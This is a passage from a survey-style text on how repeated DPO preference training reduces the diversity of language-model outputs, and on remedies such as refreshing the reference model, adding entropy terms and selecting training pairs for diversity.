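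A group can also have cyclic preferences even when each member's preferences are consistent. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) considers judges who each rank three responses at random. With five or more judges, the probability that their majority preferences form a cycle stays above a fixed positive value, however many judges there are.

### Diversity in trained language models

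Evidence from language models is less direct. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) ran repeated cycles of DPO on Qwen3-4B-Instruct to see whether traits such as misanthropy would grow stronger. The traits did not strengthen when each cycle restarted from the initial model, which also served as the reference. This is consistent with training being stable under a fixed reference, although the experiment measured traits rather than entropy.

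*Progress or Regress?* (2024) studied repeated post-training on mathematics, coding and common-sense questions. Later models answered more problems correctly on the first attempt, but the first-round model, given many attempts, also solved nearly all the problems on which they had improved. The extra rounds mostly made correct answers more likely and added little new ability, as one would expect if training concentrates probability on responses the model can already produce.

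Preference training as a whole makes models less varied. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measures a model's branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. Alignment training typically reduced it by a factor of 2 to 5, and at the start of a response it could fall from 12 to 1.2. These figures do not separate the effect of repeated rounds from the effect of a single round.

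Models also lose variety in studies where they repeatedly imitate their own outputs. *No Model Required* (2026) cites experiments in which sentence structure lost diversity fastest and creative tasks suffered most. That training has no judge to favour better responses, so its results may not carry over to online DPO.

Accuracy tests can miss changes in diversity. In *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026), two post-training methods moved three measures of diversity in opposite directions, but the chance of at least one correct answer in 8 or 32 attempts at school mathematics problems did not differ beyond noise.

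### Remedies

Refreshing the reference also has benefits. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) proposes updating it during DPO, either by replacing it with the current model every set number of steps or by gradually blending in the current model's weights. As the policy moves away from a fixed reference, the loss can become nearly flat, and moving the reference restores its curvature. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that a fixed reference can make the KL divergence unstable when the data are online. In Meta's online maths runs, refreshing the reference kept training stable.

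A compromise is to let the reference move but keep it tied to the original, as setting α below 1 does. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025) does this for image generators by limiting how far the reference diverges from the initial model. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) instead merges models from different rounds, on the grounds that a reference trained on noisy preferences passes its errors to the next round.

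A better reference schedule will not restore variety that the model has already lost. *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that DPO's ideal solution preserves the reference's probability ratio between two equally good responses. If the reference produces one correct solution nine times as often as another, the trained policy will too. The paper adds an entropy term that raises the probability of rare correct responses by a larger factor than that of common ones.

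*Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) instead selects training pairs for diversity as well as quality. It also cites experiments in which the usual direction of the KL penalty, which averages over the trained policy's responses, gave the best accuracy but the least diversity. Averaging over the reference policy's responses had the opposite effect.
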